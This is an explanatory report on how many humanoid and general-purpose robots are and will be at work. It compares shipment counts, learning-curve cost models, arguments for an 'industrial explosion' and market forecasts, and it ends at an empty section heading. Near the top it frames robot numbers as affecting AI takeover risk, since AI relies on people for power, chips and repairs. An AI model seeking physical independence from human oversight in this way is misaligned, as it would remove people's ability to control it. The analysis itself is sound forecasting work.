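# When humanoid and factory robots will be widely deployed, and what that means for AI takeover

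## What counts as a robot and as wide deployment

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves itself or other objects under computer control. Factories have used robots since the 1960s, mostly as single arms that repeat one programmed task, such as welding a car body. In the 2020s companies, many of them Chinese or American, began to build robots with a torso, two arms and often two legs, hoping that one design could do most of the manual work people do.

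A general-purpose robot is one that can switch between many manual tasks without an engineer rebuilding the job around it each time. Informed forecasts of how many will be at work in 2030 and 2040 differ by a factor of ten or more. The number matters for wages and industrial output. Because today's AI systems rely on people to supply power, make chips and repair hardware, the number also matters for the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over the human future against people's will.

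People disagree about when robots will be widely deployed partly because they count different machines as robots. The consulting firm Deloitte notes that "robot" can cover dishwashers and vacuum cleaners as well as drones, self-driving cars and humanoids. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers built 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, most of them vacuum cleaners, and about 16,000 humanoids. A claim about "millions of robots" can therefore be true already or a decade early, depending on which machines it includes.

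### Arms, mobile manipulators and humanoids

The oldest category is the industrial robot. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition. IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with at least three programmable axes, or independent directions of movement. A typical example is the R-2000 series from the Japanese company FANUC, a heavy six-axis arm that is bolted to a factory floor and spot-welds car bodies. Engineers program its path in advance, and fixtures hold every car body in the same position, so the arm needs very little perception. This simplicity also means that a new job usually requires new tooling, programming and safety arrangements.

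A mobile manipulator has one or more arms on a base that moves. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, for example, has a single arm with a suction gripper on a wheeled base, and it drives up to a truck's cargo and unloads the boxes. It handles far more variation than a welding arm does, because trailers are packed differently, but it is still specialized for boxes. The IFR classes an autonomous mobile base as a professional service robot and counts any arm mounted on it separately as an industrial robot, so one machine can appear in two sets of figures.

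A humanoid has a torso, arms and a head-like mount for its sensors, and stands on legs or wheels. The G1, from the Chinese company Unitree, walks on two legs and is about 1.3 metres tall. According to *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, the IFR requires a human-like appearance and autonomous operation in an environment designed for humans, so legs are optional. A humanoid on wheels therefore also fits the description of a mobile manipulator, and whether it is counted as a humanoid may depend on little more than whether it has a head.

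A robot's shape and its generality are separate matters. A humanoid that can only greet visitors is no more general-purpose than the welding arm. Makers of humanoids aim to build a general-purpose robot based on human movement, according to IFR's *Humanoid Robots* (2025), but they haven't succeeded. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that most current uses remain specialised and often need teleoperation.

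Teleoperation means that a person controls the robot from a distance. In a common arrangement, the operator wears a headset showing the view from the robot's cameras and holds a controller in each hand, and the robot's arms copy the operator's movements. Companies use teleoperation to do the actual job, either all the time or only when the robot gets stuck. They also use it to produce training data. The system records the camera footage together with the operator's movements, and engineers use thousands of these recordings to train a neural network to produce the movements by itself.

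The distinction matters for any count of working robots, because sales figures combine robots that save labour with robots that don't. A robot that needs its own operator to steer it saves no labour, although it may move the labour to another town or country, whereas one operator supervising twenty robots and stepping in occasionally saves a great deal. A robot that folds the same shirt all day to generate training data does no work that a customer wanted done.

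### From the factory gate to regular work

A robot can be counted when its maker builds it, when the maker ships it, or when the customer accepts and pays for it. In 2025 Unitree built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, according to China Economic Net's 廖 (2026), *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, which cites the company's listing prospectus. Customers had not yet accepted some of the shipped robots when the year ended. The choice of measure therefore changes Unitree's count by about 9%, which is too little to explain counts that differ by a factor of two.

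The gap between delivery and useful work is much larger. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies that wanted them for generating data. Carmakers, among the keenest early customers, were running pilots with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots per plant. A robot should count as "in regular productive work" only if it does a task that somebody needs done, on most working days, and would leave work undone if it stopped.

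The working stock is the number of robots in use at one time. Each year it grows by the number of robots shipped and shrinks by the number that wear out or go into storage. If shipments hold steady at S robots a year and each robot stays in use for L years, the stock levels off at S × L, when retirements match shipments.

Bank of America expects 1.2 million new humanoids in 2030, according to The Business Times. If that annual rate continued and each robot lasted five years, the stock would level off at 1.2 million × 5, or 6 million. That is an upper limit on the number in use, because some will be broken, idle or in laboratories. The five-year life is an assumption, since hardly any humanoids are old enough to show how long they last in service. Extending Denain and Rivière's growth trend backwards gives a world output of only a few hundred units in 2022.

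The stock would also take time to reach 6 million. Sales have to stay at 1.2 million a year for five years first, which in this example means about 2034. Bank of America estimates 90,000 shipments in 2026. If sales grew from there to 1.2 million in 2030 by the same percentage every year, about 91%, yearly shipments would be roughly 90,000, 172,000, 329,000, 628,000 and 1.2 million. That adds up to about 2.4 million robots by the end of 2030, or twice that year's shipments. Multiplying 2030 sales by five would therefore overstate the 2030 robot population by a factor of two and a half.

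A longer service life would hardly change the 2030 figure, since almost every robot would be less than five years old then, but it would matter a lot for 2040. With steady sales of 1.2 million a year, a ten-year life would double the eventual stock to 12 million.

The same arithmetic applies to industrial robots, a mature market. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025 and that the working stock rose by 9% to 5 million. That rise is only about 420,000 robots, so roughly 200,000 older ones must have dropped out of the stock. IFR calculates the stock from past installations, so the figure depends partly on how long robots are assumed to last. The calculation amounts to assuming about twelve years, because the installations from 2014 to 2024 in IFR's *Executive Summary WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) add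 up to about 4.5 million, slightly less than the 4.66 million it gave as the stock for 2024.

### Three levels of deployment

Deployment is niche when fewer than 1 million general-purpose robots are in regular productive work worldwide, industrial when there are between 1 million and 100 million, and workforce-scale when there are more than 100 million. The bands are wide because forecasts differ tenfold. Humanoids and other mobile manipulators count if they are general-purpose. Most of the 5 million industrial robots already in factories don't count, because each does only the set task engineers installed it for.

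Those 5 million are still a useful benchmark, and so is the number of people who do manual work. IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) gives a world average of 177 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2024, and a total stock of 4.66 million robots. Together these figures imply roughly 260 million manufacturing workers, or perhaps slightly fewer, since some industrial robots work outside manufacturing. Manual work also includes farming, building, cleaning, transport and care, and Denain and Rivière put the number of people who do physical work in the billions.

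| Level | General-purpose robots in regular productive work | Compared with 5 million industrial robots | Compared with about 260 million manufacturing workers | Yearly shipments that would sustain it, with a five-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niche use | Under 1 million | Less than a fifth | Less than 0.4% | Under 200,000 |
| Industrial use | 1 to 100 million | A fifth to 20 times | 0.4% to 38% | 200,000 to 20 million |
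| Workforce scale | Over 100 million | More than 20 times | More than 38% | Over 20 million |

At the bottom of the middle band, a million general-purpose robots would make a substantial industry, but most people would probably never come across one at work. At the top, a hundred million robots in the world's factories would mean one for every two or three manufacturing workers worldwide. South Korea, which leads all countries in robot density, has 1,220 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, or about one for every eight. If the stock of industrial robots kept growing at its 2025 rate of 9%, it would take about 35 years to go from 5 million to 100 million.

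But even 100 million robots would equal at most 5% of the world's physical workers, if those workers number in the billions, meaning at least two billion. One robot also doesn't necessarily equal one worker. A robot that runs through the night at human speed could do the work of two or three people, while one that moves at a third of human speed and stops often might not replace anyone. The levels are based on the number of robots at work, which is easier to observe than how much labour they supply.

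### How many humanoids there are now

Published counts of humanoids range from about 7,000 to about 17,000 for 2025, and from about 22,000 to over 40,000 for the first half of 2026.

| Period | Source | Humanoids | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | IFR | About 7,000 | Sales of robots above 140 cm, for commercial and professional use |
| 2025 | Deloitte | 5,000 to 7,000 | Estimated shipments for industrial use |
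| 2025 | Denain and Rivière | About 16,000 | Production of all humanoids |
| 2025 | A Chinese report of March 2026 | About 14,400 from China, implying 17,000 worldwide | Shipments, method undisclosed |
| First half of 2026 | DIGITIMES | Over 22,000 | Shipments worldwide |
| First half of 2026 | Counterpoint Research | About 22,500, worked out from one maker's share | Shipments worldwide |
| First half of 2026 | A Chinese industry body | Over 40,000 from China, implying 41,000 worldwide | Shipments, method undisclosed |
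| January to September 2026 | Counterpoint Research | Over 38,000 | Shipments worldwide |

IFR's figure for 2025 is low partly because it counted only full-size humanoids, which it defines as those above 140 cm, and the G1 is a few centimetres too short. Counterpoint Research, a market-research firm, describes the G1 series as Unitree's main seller in late 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). If that was already so in 2025, the height rule alone excludes several thousand of Unitree's 5,511 shipments. IFR also left out consumer and military humanoids. Its data come from a voluntary survey of suppliers, with 238 service-robot suppliers in the 2026 sample, and it does not scale the results up to the whole industry. All of this lowers the count, so 7,000 and 16,000 can both be roughly right.

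The federation's release describes the 7,000 humanoids as intended for applications "beyond R&D and entertainment", but its secretary general, Bieller, said that many of the robots went to research institutions. Probably the release classifies robots by what their makers designed them for, and Bieller was describing what buyers did with them. If so, fewer than 7,000 humanoids, and perhaps far fewer, entered regular productive work in 2025.

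The conflict between the 2026 figures is harder to settle. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026), published by the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, gives the lower total of over 22,000 for the first half. Two calculations from Counterpoint's figures give nearly the same number. AgiBot, the largest maker, said it shipped 9,700 humanoids in the half-year and cited Counterpoint for its 43.1% share of the world market (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, Global Times, 2026), which implies a world total of about 22,500. Counterpoint also puts shipments at over 38,000 for the first nine months and over 16,000 for the third quarter, which leaves about 22,000 for the first half.

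Zhang Feng, the head of a national humanoid industry group in China, gave a higher count, telling a Beijing conference in August that Chinese companies alone had shipped more than 40,000. The gap seems more likely to come from a difference in definition than from Counterpoint missing small manufacturers, even though China has more than 140 makers of humanoids. Counterpoint attributes 86% of first-half shipments to the five largest makers, which leaves about 3,000 robots for everyone else. For small makers alone to account for the gap, they would have had to ship around seven times as many as Counterpoint estimates. The industry group may have included small educational robots or counted units as shipped at an earlier stage, but it has not disclosed its method.

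The lower figure has better support. It is consistent with AgiBot's report that it had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September 2026. Counterpoint's market shares imply that AgiBot shipped about 14,300 in the first nine months of the year, which leaves a plausible 5,700 or so for earlier years and unsold stock. The agreement between DIGITIMES and Counterpoint is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because both may have relied on the same manufacturers' statements.

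The sources agree much more closely on where the robots come from. Zhang put China's share of first-half shipments at 97%, and TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gave nearly the same figure nine days earlier. The top five companies in Counterpoint's third-quarter ranking are all Chinese.

Mixing these counts produces large but meaningless growth rates. Chinese shipments were reported as 14,400 for 2025 and 40,000 for the first half of 2026, which would mean the annual pace rose more than fivefold. 廖 warned against that comparison because neither report explained its counting method. Denain and Rivière's figure of 16,000 for 2025 and Counterpoint's 22,500 for the first half of 2026 imply that the pace rose a little less than threefold. These figures also come from different sources, but both are meant to cover every humanoid in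 the world.

Adding up the lower yearly counts gives a total of roughly 60,000 humanoids delivered by the end of September 2026. Even if Zhang's figure is right and the third quarter was just as far above Counterpoint's count, the total was still under 100,000. That is less than a tenth of the upper limit of niche use, and it includes robots in laboratories, showrooms and storage. Counterpoint's analysts attributed most of the recent growth to theme parks, shops and reception desks, and considered factory and warehouse deployments to be still at the proof-of-concept stage.

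## The case for a fast build-up once robots are capable

People who expect a fast build-up accept that there are fewer than 100,000 humanoids today and that most do little useful work. But they expect that once robots can do most manual jobs, production will rise from thousands a year to hundreds of millions within a few years. A capable robot would cost so much less than a human worker that companies would convert whole industries to making robots. Today's sales are weak evidence against this, just as American aircraft production in 1938 was a poor guide to production in 1943.

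The claim doesn't include a date, so someone who fully accepts it can still expect few robots in 2040 if they think capable robots are a long way off.

### What a capable robot would cost

Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* makes the simplest numerical case for a fast build-up. Todd, a co-founder of the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, offers only order-of-magnitude estimates. He starts with humanoids that cost about $100,000 each and world production of perhaps 10,000 a year. He then applies a learning curve, in which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Solar energy became 20% cheaper with each doubling, and estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%, so Todd uses 20% as a reasonable middle.

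If cost falls by a fraction r with each doubling, then after n doublings:

cost = starting cost × (1 − r)ⁿ

Raising production a thousandfold takes ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. With a learning rate (r) of 0.2, the cost is multiplied by 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107, so the $100,000 robot falls to about $10,700. Todd rounds this to $10,000, roughly what it costs to manufacture a car. Learning curves are strictly based on cumulative production, but Todd applies one to yearly output. This makes little difference while output grows by a steady percentage, since the cumulative total then grows at the same rate. The learning rate matters far more. At 5% per doubling, the robot would still cost about $60,000 after ten doublings, and at 40% it would cost about $600.

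Todd thinks the price could eventually fall another tenfold, to $1,000, because a humanoid contains about a tenth of the material in a car. He doubles that to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement stay hard to make. The learning curve gives a similar figure, which makes his estimate seem less speculative. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes between 16 and 17 doublings, and a 20% price drop with each doubling brings the price to about $2,500.

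To get an hourly cost, he assumes a robot works around the clock for three years, or about 26,000 hours, and that maintenance costs a third of the purchase price each year. Electricity adds 3 cents an hour. For the AI, he supposes a person takes in or puts out about 300 tokens (the chunks of text that a language model processes) a minute, and that video needs ten times as many. That makes 180,000 tokens an hour, which cost about $10 on OpenAI's most expensive model when he wrote. If algorithms become three times more efficient every year, the $10 falls to just over a cent in six years. The first column below shows the same calculation for a robot at today's price.

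| Cost per hour of work | $100,000 robot, AI at $10 an hour | $10,000 robot, six years later | $2,000 robot, six years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $3.80 | $0.38 | $0.08 |
| Maintenance | $3.80 | $0.38 | $0.08 |
| Electricity | $0.03 | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| AI computation | $10.00 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Total | About $17.60 | About $0.80 | About $0.20 |

American labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour, so a robot that could do their work might be worth buying even at today's price. Buyers wouldn't have to wait for the learning curve to lower prices, which supports the case for a fast start.

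The totals depend on the robot surviving three years of continuous work. One reader pointed out that a car driven twenty hours a day would cover about a million miles in that time, and put annual maintenance at closer to 220% of the purchase price. For a $10,000 robot, that maintenance would cost about $2.50 an hour, still far below a rich-country wage. Early failure is a bigger problem, because a $10,000 robot that lasted only a month would cost about $14 an hour in hardware alone.

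### Turning car factories into robot factories

Billions of people do physical jobs, so Todd thinks demand could quickly reach about a billion robots a year, and perhaps ten billion eventually. He says this assumes robots that truly substitute for workers. He expects early robots to be "janky", which would keep demand lower.

For supply, he compares the weight of robots with the weight of cars. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at roughly 1,500 kg each:

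90 million × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg of cars a year

135 billion kg ÷ 80 kg per robot = 1.7 billion robots

1.7 billion × 50% conversion efficiency = about 840 million robots

Todd rounds this to a billion a year and thinks industry could reach that rate in under five years, because car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War. One year at that rate would produce more than eight times the 100 million robots that mark the start of workforce-scale deployment.

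The estimate depends most on the assumption that manufacturing capacity can be measured in kilograms. Most of a car's weight is in pressed steel, castings, glass and other parts that have no close equivalent in a robot, while a robot is densely packed with motors, gears and sensors. Todd assumes 50% efficiency to allow for this difference, but he has no data to support that figure and asks readers who know about manufacturing how feasible the conversion is. Even if the true efficiency were 5%, the converted factories would still produce 84 million robots a year.

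If robots need a part that car factories can't make, output would depend on the supply of that part, however much steel the car industry could press. Denain and Rivière think that reducers, the precision gearboxes in a robot's joints, currently limit humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, though they expect the limit to rise.

In a comment that Todd prints below his essay, a reader raises a similar objection. The reader argues that factories usually stop because a component hasn't arrived, which is why suppliers cluster around every large car plant. The reader also thinks humanoids are less like cars than like surgical robots or the vacuum chambers used in chipmaking, which technicians build by hand and calibrate one at a time, and expects the move from laboratory to factory to take 20 years. This is one person's judgement, and it rests partly on crediting a humanoid with 240 independent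 movements, which looks too high, but the reader has identified the right weakness in the case for a fast build-up.

Todd also gives a slower path in case the conversion fails. There were many years in which Tesla more than doubled its car production, and at one doubling a year, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years. At 30% a year, which large companies have sustained, it would take about 44. World output has risen since he wrote, and will exceed 50,000 robots in 2026 if the fourth quarter matches the third, which would leave about 14 doublings. But Todd doesn't expect historical rates to hold, because AI good enough to run capable robots would also help to plan and manage factories. He guesses that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all thinking, could make the expansion two to ten times faster than any precedent.

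### People as hands for AI

Much of this reasoning comes from Carl Shulman, an independent researcher whose work Todd had followed for years, so their agreement on a billion robots a year isn't independent confirmation. In a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman considered how AI that had already overtaken people at thinking would get things done in the physical world. There would be very few robots at first, because manufacturers make only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year. But the car industry makes more than 60 million cars a year, which is enough machinery by mass for a billion human-sized robots.

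Shulman suggests that human labour could fill the early shortage. Billions of people have hands and smartphones, and an AI could watch through a worker's camera and coach each movement through a headset. People with no training, including office workers whose jobs AI had taken over, could then do skilled construction or assembly work. Shulman thinks this could raise productivity five- or tenfold, leaving aside the delay in making new tools for the workers. He also thinks a robot industry ten times the size of today's car industry would take up about a third of the current economy and build ten billion humanoids a year.

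Shulman also explains why a quick financial return doesn't guarantee quick growth. A $50,000 robot that does work worth $300,000 a year pays for itself in two months, but its price assumes that the factory's cost is spread over ten years of output. A system that doubles in size every year has to build a new factory for this year's robots, so those robots bear nearly all of its cost, and capital costs per robot can rise tenfold. He expects mass production, better designs and the removal of human wages to offset the increase. He estimates that the robot population would double in less than a year, and later in months.

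Governments could forbid a fast build-up, and Todd lists a public backlash among the things that might stop it. In a 2024 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman argued that countries with looser rules would put pressure on the rest. If the United States blocked robot factories and the United Arab Emirates could multiply its income a hundredfold by allowing them, he thinks the Emirates would go ahead, and stricter countries would then feel pressure to relax their rules for fear of falling behind economically and militarily. This is a strong argument that a ban in one country would fail, but it is weaker if the important suppliers are in a few countries that could agree on limits.

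### The industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar turn these ideas into a sequence of three stages. They have low confidence in the note's numbers. They expect AI to automate thinking before manual work, because written records of how people think are plentiful while recordings of physical work are scarce. They also expect robots to improve more slowly than AI, estimating that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years and AI algorithms every year or less.

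In the first stage, AI directs human workers, as Shulman described. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would produce a one-time gain of about tenfold in physical output. Within a firm, the best manual workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one, so coaching might double output per worker. The best-run firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so better management might triple it. Moving office workers into manual jobs might double the manual workforce. Together these gains would multiply output by twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round to ten. The workforce seems unlikely to double outside rich countries, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide.

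David Manheim, who researches catastrophic risks, objected that the estimate for individual workers assumes their performance is normally distributed, with hardly anyone several times better than average. He suspects the distribution is fat-tailed, with a few people many times better than the rest. He argued that counting the dishes a cook prepares would hide this, because it ignores quality, consistency and whether the work can be scaled up. If he is right, AI coaching could achieve much more than Davidson and Hadshar suppose.

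Todd replied that studies usually find normally distributed output even when they use objective measures, though he allowed that they might miss effects such as team morale. Another participant doubted that even perfect coaching would lift today's least productive workers to the top 0.1%. Manheim had no data on manual workers and thought the difference wouldn't show up in the figures people collect. Present evidence favors Todd's view. In any case, a fatter tail in worker output would enlarge the one-time gain without changing how fast robots multiply afterwards.

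### Why robots that build robots multiply exponentially

The second stage begins when robots replace the human workers. At present people do most of the work of making robots, so the number of robots already in use has little effect on next year's output. If robots did all of it, including the mining, the machining and the construction of new factories, output would rise with the number of robots available. Suppose that a million robots and their factories can make another million in a year. The resulting two million make two million more in the following year, and the year after that begins with four million. If the doubling time is T years, a stock of N₀ robots grows in t years to:

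N = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Davidson and Hadshar picture an array of factories and machines, many of them nothing like a person, that can collectively make every part of the array, so no single robot has to be able to copy itself.

The speed of the build-up then depends on the doubling time, T. Growing from a million robots to a billion takes ten doublings, which is 10 years if each takes one year and 20 if each takes two. According to Davidson and Hadshar, the most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took about six years. At that pace, the same growth would take about 60 years.

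They estimate T in two ways. The first is to calculate how quickly factories could produce new equipment worth as much as their existing capital. American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints billions, evidently by mistake), so it could double its capital in about two years if it produced nothing else. They think better management by AI would cut this by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. The calculation leaves out the power stations, mines and roads that manufacturing relies on, which a self-expanding system would also have to multiply.

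The other way is to calculate how long a robot would take to earn back its price. A humanoid at today's cost that worked as well as the best human workers would need about five months. Allowing for the construction of new factories raises that to one to two years, and removing the cost of human thinking from the price brings it back to about one. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less, and they give its result as "on the order of a year" in the main text but a few years in an appendix. Neither figure is outlandish, since solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in number about every two years when demand was high.

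*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) also concludes from American industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, had suggested that Davidson and Hadshar compare output with capital, so his result extends theirs more than it tests it.

Growth could also speed up. As robots become cheaper to make, the same number of robots can build more in a year. Davidson and Hadshar looked at how many times production had to double in other industries before costs halved, and concluded that robot numbers would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. Todd's 20% learning curve corresponds to about three doublings. Suppose the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each and the next three take three months each. The stock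 then grows 512-fold in five and a quarter years, compared with nine years if every doubling took a year. If this pattern continued indefinitely, the number of robots would become infinite within six years, so something must slow it down.

In the third stage, machines become very small, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar take this as evidence that an industrial system could eventually double in days or weeks. They put the maximum number of humanoids at about 100 trillion, which is how many 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power if each used as little energy as a human body.

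Extending the learning curves that far gives doubling times from a few days to less than a second, which mainly shows that the curves stop being informative long before that point. As Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge, some other kind of equipment might improve more slowly than robots and slow the whole build-up. Robots can reach workforce scale without any of this third stage.

### A billion a year within a year?

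Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, gave the shortest estimate in a reply to Todd. He guessed that production would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence, if the AI directed the whole process and governments waived the usual permits.

He started with a case without superintelligence, in which countries treat humanoids as the key to winning a war. His quick look at wartime aircraft production suggested that output rose tenfold in one to two years, then doubled every year. From this he inferred that humanoid output would grow tenfold each year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years.

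But the wartime record he describes supports a slower path. A tenfold rise takes output from 10,000 to 100,000 in one or two years, and at one doubling a year it would take another 13 years to reach a billion. Todd made the milder point that the wartime economies didn't quite keep up tenfold growth for five years, though he agreed that superintelligence might make the process another five times faster. The one-year figure therefore depends almost entirely on what superintelligence could do, and there are no historical cases to test that against.

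| Estimate | What has to happen first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, with car factories converted | Robots can replace human workers | About a billion robots a year in under five years |
| Todd, without conversion | Robots can replace human workers | A billion a year after 17 years of annual doubling |
| Shulman on the Dwarkesh Podcast | AI surpasses people at thinking and directs human workers | Robot numbers double in under a year, later in months |
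| Davidson and Hadshar | AI and robots can do all cognitive and physical work | Robot numbers double in one to a few years, eventually in days or weeks |
| Binder | Full automation of the economy | Output doubles about every year |
| Kokotajlo | Superintelligence runs production and governments cooperate | A billion robots a year within about a year |

### What manufacturers have promised and delivered

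Manufacturers are already planning to build robots in large numbers, before the robots are capable. Tesla has the most ambitious targets. It told shareholders in early 2026 that its first production line for the Optimus humanoid, in Fremont, California, would make a million a year. AutoSpies' *Tesla Targets Production Of 10 Million Optimus Robots Annually* (2026) reports a longer-term target of 10 million a year for a plant in Texas.

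Tesla's record on nearer targets is poor. *20 bin dolarlık gelecek*, published in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ in January 2026, reported that production had begun ahead of schedule and that Tesla planned to have thousands of Optimus robots working in its own factories and those of its first partners by the end of the year. But production on the Fremont line was only just starting in October. Playtech's *Elon Musk recunoaște că robotul Tesla Optimus are încă probleme serioase* reports several postponements before Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, set late 2027 as the date for the first deliveries to other companies.

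According to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert 2026), Musk told investors in October that Tesla had most of its production line for a million Optimus robots a year in place. He said it would take at least a year to reach the full rate of about 20,000 robots a week, because engineers were still changing parts of the design. The hand was the main difficulty, along with custom gears, the AI and the risk that a robot would wear out after a month of use. Tesla also plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy". Those robots would count in production figures without doing any work for customers.

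Some coverage made the schedule sound firmer than that. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) presented 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027 as Musk's aim. Even if Tesla met that target, most of the first million robots would arrive in 2028. Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that Musk said at the 3 December meeting that he expected a useful Optimus, made at scale, around the last quarter of 2027. Tesla hasn't said how many robots it has built at Fremont. 易's *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (2026) points out that Tesla's October report left the entry for Optimus capacity blank and gave no figures for orders or sales.

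Boston Dynamics, the American robot maker owned by Hyundai, has announced that tens of thousands of its Atlas humanoids will work in Hyundai's plants, according to Yeniçağ. Carmakers' pilots so far are far smaller. AgiBot, the world's largest humanoid maker, is shipping about 19,000 robots a year, judging by its shipments for the first nine months of 2026. Tesla designed its Fremont line to produce roughly fifty times that many.

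The Fremont line is also a small test of Todd's conversion argument, since Tesla put it where it used to build the Model S and Model X. Todd's figures imply about nine robots for every car, so building a million robots a year would use the capacity for roughly 107,000 cars, which is plausible for one production line. Musk announced the end of the two car models early in 2026, and Tesla had installed most of the robot line by October, which is fast enough to fit Todd's five-year timeline. But Musk says Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and he expects the slowest part of the supply chain to set the rate of production.

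## The case for steady growth: market and crowd forecasts

Most published forecasts of robot numbers come from investment banks, consultancies and market-research firms. These firms expect robots to get better and cheaper gradually and customers to adopt them one industry at a time, rather than industry converting suddenly to making robots. The growth they forecast is smooth but can be fast, and in some forecasts sales nearly double every year for a decade. Even so, the highest of these forecasts for 2035 is 30 million robots a year, about 3% of the billion a year that Todd thinks converted car factories could make.

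### How forecasters arrive at a number

Forecasters usually start with the jobs a robot might do. In *Humanoid Robot*, a Goldman Sachs report for investors, Du and Isayama (2024) chose car manufacturing and four dangerous kinds of work: coal mining, hazardous chemicals, disaster rescue and nuclear reactor maintenance. They estimated that if robots replaced 5%, 10% or 15% of these workers, demand would range from 1.1 million to 3.5 million humanoids. Their figures imply a pool of about 23 million workers, nearly half of them coal miners, so the result depends heavily on whether humanoids can work in mines. The range is for the total number of robots in use at one time, so annual sales could be much lower.

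Forecasters expect humanoids to become much cheaper by 2030. Malinga (2026), in *Humanoid robots closer to commercial reality*, reports that the research firm IDTechEx expects the average price to fall from about $114,700 in 2024 to $37,000 in 2030. Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) puts the cost of parts for a Chinese-made humanoid at $35,000 in 2025. The bank's analysts expect larger production runs and better component design to bring that cost below $17,000 by 2030.

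Forecasters then compare the price with the wages a robot would save:

payback time = purchase price ÷ (yearly wages saved − yearly running cost)

Suppose a $37,000 robot replaces one worker who costs $20 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, and needs $12,000 of maintenance a year. It saves $28,000 a year and pays for itself in about 16 months. If it works at half a person's speed, it saves only $8,000 a year and takes more than four and a half years to pay for itself. Du and Isayama assume a robot lasts five years, so by then it would be nearly worn out.

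Du and Isayama based their payback chart on a robot twice as productive as a human worker, which in this example would cut the payback time to between six and seven months. They concluded that humanoids could become economic in factories between 2024 and 2027, and in homes between 2028 and 2031. A forecaster can therefore predict the price correctly and still get the date wrong by years if the robot is slow. IDTechEx thinks a humanoid in a busy factory could cost less than $5 an hour by about 2030, but warns that much of the advantage disappears if the robot is often idle.

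The last step is the adoption curve, meaning how quickly customers buy once the payback time is short enough. There is hardly any data on humanoids to fit such a curve to, so forecasters use data from older products or their own judgement. *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), by the German consultancy Roland Berger, draws partly on how supply chains grew in other industries. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) forecasts slow adoption until the mid-2030s, then rapid growth to more than 1 billion humanoids in use by 2050. It forecasts that adoption in American homes will depend on income, with 3% of households earning $50,000 to $75,000 owning a humanoid by 2050, compared with 33% of those earning more than $200,000.

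Many countries are running short of workers, which is the main reason to expect a large market for robots even if they stay worse than people. In Roland Berger's figures, China's working-age population falls from 987 million in 2025 to 745 million in 2050, or by nearly 10 million people a year. Replacing a tenth of that yearly loss, one robot per person, would take about a million robots a year. But a shortage only raises what companies will pay for a capable robot, without making robots capable, and it also encourages companies to buy conventional machines. Roland Berger acknowledges that existing equipment can already do many of the simple jobs planned for the first humanoids.

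### What the forecasters have to gain

Du and Isayama's report opens with a notice that Goldman Sachs does or seeks to do business with companies covered in its research, and may have a conflict of interest. The bank pays its analysts partly based on profits that include investment-banking revenue, but generally bars them from owning shares in the companies they cover.

Morgan Stanley also recommends investments. In the podcast *The Rise of the Humanoid Economy*, its analysts Adam Jonas and Sheng Zhong discussed a market of $5 trillion by 2050 (Jonas and Zhong, 2025). Jonas warned that such scenarios contain "a lot of false precision", and soon after, Zhong told investors it was "not too early to invest". Roland Berger, which sells advice to manufacturers, devotes a chapter to how they should position themselves in the new market. Market-research firms sell their full reports, and the headline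 figures help advertise them.

These interests have no clear, consistent effect on the forecasts. Goldman Sachs has one of the lower forecasts for 2035, and several older forecasts proved too low. The interests may have more influence on which forecasts get published, because a firm that expects no market for humanoids has little reason to write a report about it. Du and Isayama noted that investors' opinions ranged from an eventual 200 million robots to humanoids never working at all, but no market report takes the latter view.

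### The forecasts side by side

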